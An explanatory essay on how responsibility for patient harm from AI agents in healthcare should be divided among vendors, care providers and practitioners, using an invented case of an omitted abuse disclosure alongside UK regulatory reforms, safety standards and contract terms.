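How easily a party could have prevented the harm should decide responsibility only between parties who knew about the risk or should have known. In the invented case, the mother could have prevented the harm most easily, by putting her warning in the first line of her message, but it would be absurd to hold her responsible because she did not know that software would summarise what she wrote.

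Assigning responsibility to whoever benefits most can conflict with assigning it to whoever has control. If an agent saves a health service £200,000 a year in staff time and earns the vendor £30,000, the service benefits more, but that is a poor reason to hold the service responsible for a faulty update it could neither see nor refuse. Benefit is a better guide to who should pay for harm that occurs even when everyone has taken proper care, because otherwise the injured patient bears the loss while others keep the savings.

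When a small vendor's mistake harms a patient, the hospital is often better able to pay compensation. The patient should not have to wait while the two argue, so it makes sense for the hospital to pay first and then recover the money from the vendor. If the hospital could not recover the money, the vendor would have less reason to test its product.

The party with the knowledge and control to prevent a harm, whether vendor or care provider, should be responsible for preventing it. If both could prevent it, the responsibility should fall on the one that can do so at lower cost. The party better able to compensate the patient should pay first, but ability to pay should not determine who bears the loss in the end.

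### The case for each party

The best argument for placing the main responsibility on the vendor is that it can correct a fault for every customer at once. The vendor chooses the language model, writes the instructions and designs the approval screen. It can also pool error reports from many sites and find faults that no single site could detect. A care provider cannot rewrite the software, and a practitioner usually cannot see its settings.

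The vendor can reply that it doesn't control how customers use its product. A health service may buy an agent for appointments and then let it handle every message from parents. The vendor may have no access to those messages, for good privacy reasons, and cannot know which homes are unsafe. This reply is persuasive about local decisions, but much weaker when the vendor advertised the agent for that use or could have foreseen it.

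The care provider decided to use AI on people who had no say. It sets permissions and staffing, knows what kinds of patients it serves, and can refuse to buy a system. Giving it the main responsibility also gives the patient one organisation to approach, which they already have a relationship with.

However, the care provider may not have chosen the tool. NHS England supplied Copilot nationally, and its Midlands region picked a single supplier of note-taking software. A GP practice with eight staff cannot test a language model on thousands of messages. When a national or regional body chooses the tool, that body should test it as thoroughly as a large buyer could, and the practice should answer for how it uses the tool.

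There is a strong case for practitioners keeping some responsibility. They may be the only people who know the patient, and they would have less reason to check the software if they could blame every mistake on it. Harvard Medical School published recommendations that clinicians remain legally responsible for patient care and clinical decisions, and that AI companies accept part of the liability if health systems adopt AI widely and the companies' tools lead to harm.

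Some doctors in the United States are campaigning for more protection than that, as Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*. A complete shield would go too far, because it would protect a doctor who had plenty of time and ignored an obvious error. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports that the American Medical Association instead gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and argues that each must be accountable for its own part.

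Making practitioners the main safeguard makes sense only if they can catch the errors. Most of the doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment missed any given error in an AI-drafted reply. A rule that relies on practitioners to stop such errors will often punish them for a failure their employer could have predicted.

### How blame settles on the person nearest the harm

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it. This protects the technology and the companies behind it rather than the operator.

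One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, so the operators assumed the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position. The mailing system in the mother's case had a similar weakness, because it confirmed only that the letter had gone out.

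In a clinical setting, blame falls on the practitioner partly because the log records who approved the output, and partly because retraining one nurse costs much less than replacing the software. An employer can retrain the nurse quickly and tell the family that it has acted, but the next nurse will still have the same software and the same rota.

Practitioners are sometimes at fault. Safety investigators use a "substitution test", which asks whether another competent person would probably have done the same thing in the same conditions. If most would have, disciplining the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat, but someone who left unread a message that most would have opened has more to explain.

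A related term, "liability sink", concerns legal claims more than public blame. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues applied it to clinicians in 2024. Medical Protection, a membership organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, has since built a campaign around it with *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026). It argues that a doctor may be negligent for rejecting a correct AI recommendation or for following a wrong one. Either way, the doctor is the obvious person to sue, despite having little control over how the system reached its answer.

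Its June 2026 paper illustrates the risk with two hypothetical patients. In one example, a 69-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. An AI tool uses her blood tests to recommend a higher dose, and her GP agrees. A week later she has a severe bleed that requires surgery and intensive care. In the other, AI finds nothing wrong on a 64-year-old man's chest X-ray. A radiologist, reassured by this, also misses an abnormality. Six months later the man has incurable lung cancer.

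Medical Protection argues that the manufacturer should share liability in both the warfarin case and the X-ray case, but the facts support this less clearly than it suggests. A stomach illness can strengthen warfarin's effect. If the tool could not take the illness into account and the vendor had stated this in the instructions, the GP was the one who knew about the danger. If the vendor had claimed that the tool allowed for recent illness, or had never tested it on such patients, the vendor should bear much more of the liability. In the X-ray case, the radiologist had the whole image and could have reached an independent view. The vendor's share would depend on whether the tool missed abnormalities more often than the vendor had claimed.

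The term also needs care in the NHS, where a nurse or GP will rarely pay compensation personally because state-backed schemes cover the claim. Taxpayers fund the compensation, but the practitioner may still face a complaint, an investigation or a referral to a regulator. Doctors in private practice have to arrange their own cover, often through organisations such as Medical Protection. Medical Protection therefore has a financial interest in moving claims to manufacturers.

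### Medical Protection's proposed reform

Medical Protection wants Parliament to classify AI systems as products and make their producers strictly liable for defects, adapting the EU's new directive to the UK. It expects that doctors would use AI more readily if they knew who was liable, and that developers would have a stronger reason to design and test their tools well. It also expects that responsibility would be divided more fairly along the supply chain, and that the NHS and individual clinicians would not have to bear the cost of defects they did not create.

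The second benefit is the most persuasive, because a vendor that pays for the harm its defects cause has a financial reason to look for them. The first is less certain. Doctors would still be liable for their own negligence even if the manufacturer were strictly liable, so a cautious doctor might still hesitate.

One objection is that vendors would have to buy more insurance, and some small ones might leave the market. ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that US regulation of AI devices throughout their working life has already raised costs and concentrated the market in fewer, well-funded vendors. That argument is about regulation, but high insurance costs could have the same effect.

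Suppose an agent handles a million messages a year, and its defects injure two patients, who each lose £100,000 that they could not now recover by proving negligence. Strict liability would add about 20p to the cost of each message, plus the insurer's margin and legal fees. The two patients already bear the £200,000 cost themselves, and the reform would spread it across everyone who uses the service.

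People disagree about how far healthcare AI can be regulated without stifling innovation, and their views partly reflect their interests. In evidence that the UK's medicines and medical devices regulator collected this year, 65 per cent of industry respondents considered the current framework for healthcare AI restrictive, while 77 per cent of patients and members of the public considered it too loose. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme, argues that the choice between regulating AI and innovating with it is a false one, because much innovation depends on institutions that people trust. In any case, vendors that also sell in the EU will soon have to insure against strict liability there.

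The other main objection is that the care provider controls how the agent is used. A knife manufacturer is not liable for every injury its knives cause, and an agent that is safe for booking appointments may be dangerous when it answers disclosures of abuse. Strict liability can account for this, because the claimant must still prove a defect, and a court can consider the instructions and the uses the producer could reasonably expect. It would not make a vendor liable for a hospital's decision to ignore a clear warning. The reform would cover cases that current law does not, where software fails and nobody was negligent, but the vendor and care provider would still have to agree on their responsibilities before an agent goes live.

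Medical Protection also supports a 2025 white paper which recommended that AI tools give clinicians information instead of recommendations until the law changes. That might help the GP in the warfarin case, who would then have to choose the dose. It would not help the mother, because a summary is already information.

### The National Commission and the government's response

In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence closed in February 2026 with 761 responses, about two-thirds of them from individuals. MHRA (2026) reports that three-quarters of the patients and members of the public who responded called the law on liability for AI tools insufficient, meaning unfit for AI. Among healthcare professionals, 50 per cent called it insufficient and 36 per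 cent thought it worked in most cases but had gaps. The corresponding figures for healthcare providers were 49 and 33 per cent. Industry respondents were more satisfied, with 62 per cent saying the law worked in most cases but had gaps and 14 per cent considering it sufficient.

These figures do not measure public opinion, because people chose whether to respond and those with strong views were probably more likely to. The differences between groups are still informative. The respondents who would pay more under stricter product liability were the least likely to call existing law unfit.

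Respondents agreed much less about what should replace it. When the MHRA asked where liability should lie after a patient comes to harm, some chose the professional, others the healthcare provider and others the manufacturer. Many wanted to divide liability according to each party's role. The question suggested two scenarios, in which a professional either overrides a correct AI answer or follows an incorrect one. In both, the AI advises and a person decides, so the answers give little guidance about AI agents that act before a person decides.

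The National Commission into the Regulation of AI published its report on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* describes a "shared-responsibility model" in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals, regulators and others each have distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. The Commission aims to ensure that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support.

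The report also recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring healthcare organisations together to ensure patients can obtain redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. Healthcare providers would get a toolbox for judging whether they are ready to use a product safely, and the MHRA would gain stronger powers, including the ability to fine manufacturers that break the rules.

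*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the official summary, describes staged authorisation for new AI models and compares it to a learner driver's L-plates. A model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and gain fuller authorisation as it was shown to be safe in practice. This resembles Utah's prescribing pilots and has the same weakness, since a few hundred cases without a serious failure cannot rule out a rare one. The Commission also wants monitoring to continue throughout a device's working life, which would help find failures that the early stages miss.

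Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a liability sink, and its view that professionals should not be accountable for risks they cannot realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the Commission did not specifically recommend changing product liability law. The Commission's model therefore covers who should prevent harm more fully than who should pay for it.

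MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, and sets out initial priorities and next steps. Acceptance does not give hospitals new contract terms or patients new rights. As a modest first practical step, the MHRA has opened applications for a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches, according to Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The new phase will focus on monitoring devices already in use.

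Some of the tools most likely to mishandle a disclosure may remain outside these reforms. NHS England advised in 2025 that software that uses generative AI to summarise consultations was probably a medical device. HTN reports that under newer MHRA guidance, some products intended only to transcribe, summarise or draft letters for a clinician to review are not regulated as devices. The vendor of the agent in the mother's case could try to rely on the MHRA guidance, although its product also files records and sends letters. A tool that writes up a social worker's home visit will usually fall outside device regulation too. For these products, safety standards and contracts mainly determine how responsibility is divided.

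### Whether shared responsibility leaves nobody responsible

Critics of shared responsibility fear that each party will rely on the others. This can make a system less safe than it would be with one responsible party. Suppose a single reviewer catches 90 per cent of dangerous letters and misses 10 per cent. Two equally careful reviewers whose mistakes were independent would both miss only 1 per cent. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 60 per cent, they will both miss:

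0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

That is 16 per cent, which is worse than the single careful reviewer.

The criticism applies to agreements that make everyone responsible for "safe use" in general. Such wording gives no one a specific task, so no one can fail at it. The remedy is for both organisations to answer to the mother for what happened, while each duty, such as testing the agent on disclosures of abuse, has one named holder. Others may check that the holder has done it, but the holder remains responsible.

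The agreement will not assign every risk in advance, so it needs to say who handles unassigned risks by default. The care provider is the best choice because it decides whether the agent runs. If it discovers an unassigned risk, it should stop the affected function until someone takes responsibility for that risk. It need not bear the final cost if the vendor knew about the risk and did not disclose it.

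Gaps are especially likely where one party hands something to another. For example, a vendor may send notice of an update to a hospital address that nobody reads. Each handover therefore needs a named recipient as well as a sender, and the change should wait until the recipient has confirmed receipt.

### Safety standards for the manufacturer and the deploying organisation

England already has two standards that divide safety work between vendor and care provider. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Both cover health IT generally, including products that are not medical devices.

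Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each organisation keeps a hazard log, which lists what could harm a patient, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what will reduce the risk. It also writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer gives its safety case to the deploying organisation, which must then assess the system in its own setting. Both organisations must revisit their work when the system changes.

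In the mother's case, the vendor's hazard log should have contained an entry such as "summary omits a disclosure of abuse". If the vendor's only control was to assume that a clinician would check the summary, the health service should have copied that assumption into its own log and asked whether it was true in its wards and clinics. Nurses with 22 seconds for each message could not have done the check, so the service would have had to change the rota, ask the vendor for another control or refuse to go live.

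The standards work badly if both parties treat them as paperwork. A vendor can shift responsibility for almost any hazard to the customer by writing "user to verify output". The standards set no maximum rate of omissions, and regulators do not normally approve the safety case before the system goes live. A health service should accept user checking as a control only if it has measured how often its users catch the error.

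The current versions of both standards date from 2018, before health services used agents built on language models. NHS England has been reviewing them, so vendors and care providers need to check which version applies. The underlying law covers health services and adult social care, so a council that buys a note-taking tool for its children's social workers may have no duty to follow either standard. It could still ask for the same documents in its contract.

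American hospitals have comparable guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits them, and the Coalition for Health AI. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) lists requirements that include audit logs, strict access controls and reporting adverse events to the governing board. According to the article, the guidelines are likely to affect liability even though they are not law. English courts could likewise treat a failure to follow DCB0160 as evidence that a hospital was careless.

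### Contract terms, and the disclaimers that defeat them

A contract can turn a general duty into a promise the care provider can enforce. The figures in the table are examples, and the right ones depend on what the agent does.

| Subject | A term the care provider can enforce | A clause that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The agent omits no more than 1 per cent of disclosures in an agreed set of test messages | Outputs may contain errors, and the user must verify them |
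| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice with new test results, and the customer can delay the change | The vendor may update the service at any time |
| Logs | The customer can obtain inputs, outputs, versions and tool calls within two working days | Logs are the vendor's confidential property |
| Incidents | The vendor warns every customer within 24 hours of learning about a serious fault at any site | The customer alone must monitor its use |
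| Indemnity | The vendor repays compensation and legal costs so far as its product caused them | The customer must repay the vendor for any claim that arises from its use |
| Insurance | The vendor keeps enough cover for the largest likely claim, including claims that arrive years later | The policy excludes harm from AI |

The contract terms depend on one another. A promise about performance is hard to enforce without logs, and an indemnity from a company with no money or insurance is worth little. Notice of a change helps only if the care provider has time to test the change and can refuse it.

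A disclaimer can undo these terms even if it appears elsewhere in the contract. Suppose a court values the mother's injuries at £100,000 and finds the vendor 60 per cent responsible. The health service pays her in full and expects to recover £60,000. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees of £30,000, the service recovers only that amount and is left paying £70,000, although it was only 40 per cent responsible.

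English law limits disclaimers mainly to protect the injured person. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its own negligence. The mother could therefore sue a careless vendor whatever its terms. But in *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire)* (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the Act did not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them would ultimately bear the cost of an injury. A health service that signs without reading the indemnity clause may agree to pay for the vendor's mistakes.

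Doctors' organisations have begun to oppose such terms. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the American Medical Association's framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist giving broad indemnities, especially where they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients. A fair indemnity would exclude harm that the customer caused by ignoring instructions or removing a safeguard.

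A single GP practice has little power to change a large vendor's terms, but a buyer acting for half a million NHS staff has a great deal. The Commission's recommendation on contracts would help small care providers most if national buyers wrote these terms once for every practice to use.

Vendors may also describe human review as part of their product's safety. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes an executive at Accurx, which makes a note-taking tool, as saying that clinicians review and sign off every note before it reaches the record. The company also audits a random sample of notes each month and uses the results to improve the product. Accurx is responsible for the audit and can produce evidence of it, but its customers do the sign-off, so the value of that check depends on how much time they give their staff.

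### Dividing responsibility for the omitted disclosure

In the mother's case, the division could look like this.

| Duty | Holder | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent on messages that mention abuse briefly, and tell customers how often it omits the abuse | Vendor | Test messages and results for each version |
| Design a screen that shows the original message and requires a separate decision on each letter | Vendor | Design records and trials with nurses |
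| Collect reports of omissions from all sites and warn every customer | Vendor | Dated reports and warnings |
| Decide which messages the agent may handle and which letters it may send | A named executive at the health service | A signed decision with reasons |
| Block letters to homes that may be unsafe until a person has checked | The health service's clinical safety officer | Permission settings and test results |
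| Give nurses enough time and training, and measure what they catch | The nurses' manager | Rotas, training records and results from seeded errors |
| Read the message before approving a letter, or hold the letter and report that there is no time | Nurse | The review record and any concern raised |
| Contact the mother safely, explain what happened and correct the record | The health service's safeguarding lead | Incident file and the corrected entry |

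The health service should answer to the mother for the whole outcome, because it is the only organisation she chose to deal with. How much it then recovers from the vendor should depend on the evidence in the third column. If the vendor never tested the agent on disclosures of abuse, although it could have foreseen them, it should bear much of the cost. If the vendor tested the agent, reported an omission rate of 2 per cent and advised customers to read every message before sending a letter, most of the cost should stay with the service.

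The vendor and the service should both answer for the screen. The vendor hid the messages behind a link and allowed approval in batches, and the service bought the product with that design. The nurse owes an explanation of what she did, but she had too little time to deserve much blame, if any.

The company that made the underlying language model has no row in the table, because it did not know how the vendor would use the model. It would deserve one if it had known that the model tended to drop short passages from long messages but had not told the vendor.

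### An unannounced update, a removed check and five seconds per item

Suppose the health service tested the agent, found that it omitted 2 per cent of disclosures, and accepted that risk with safeguards. The vendor then changes the underlying model without telling anyone, and the new version omits 25 per cent. The mother's message arrives the next day.

The vendor now has more control and knowledge than the care provider, so it should bear most of the cost. It could also have prevented the problem with little effort. Running 20 test messages containing disclosures through the new version would have produced about 5 omissions on average, compared with 0.4 from the old one. The vendor could not excuse itself by blaming the model developer for the change, because it could have stayed on a fixed version of the model or tested each new one before releasing it.

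Nobody could expect the service to discover the fault in a day, but its share of the responsibility would grow with time. If the mother had written six months later, the service would have to explain why its own checks had not found a fault that affected one disclosure in four. If the vendor had emailed 30 days' notice with the new results and the service had not opened the email, most of the responsibility would move to the service.

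Suppose the vendor's product required nurses to open the original message before approving any letter, and the health service switched that requirement off to clear a backlog, although the instructions warned against it. The service removed the safeguard knowing why it was there, so it should bear most of the cost. American law may be moving in the same direction. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* describes emerging frameworks under which an organisation that substantially modifies an AI system or intentionally misuses it may count as a developer. If both parties contribute to the harm, each could be liable for the whole amount.

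The vendor would still have to explain the omission and why a customer could disable such an important safeguard with one setting. If its records showed that 30 of its 50 customers had done so, it knew that the product did not work in practice as its safety case assumed, and it should have redesigned the check or made customers record who had approved turning it off.

Finally, suppose the nurse has five seconds for each item. Forty messages take her 3 minutes and 20 seconds, although reading them properly would take 80 minutes. No nurse could do the check in that time, however skilled or careful. The manager who set the pace should answer for it, along with the executive who relied on the nurse's review as a safeguard. If the vendor had advertised that staff could approve a letter in five seconds, it should share the responsibility, because it encouraged the practice that made its own safeguard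 useless.

The nurse's one remaining duty would be to tell someone that she cannot do the review. Her professional code requires her to raise concerns about risks to patients. If she had reported the problem in March and the service had changed nothing by June, her report would be strong evidence against the service. If she had said nothing, a forum could ask her why, but it should also ask whether her employer had given her a safe way to refuse.
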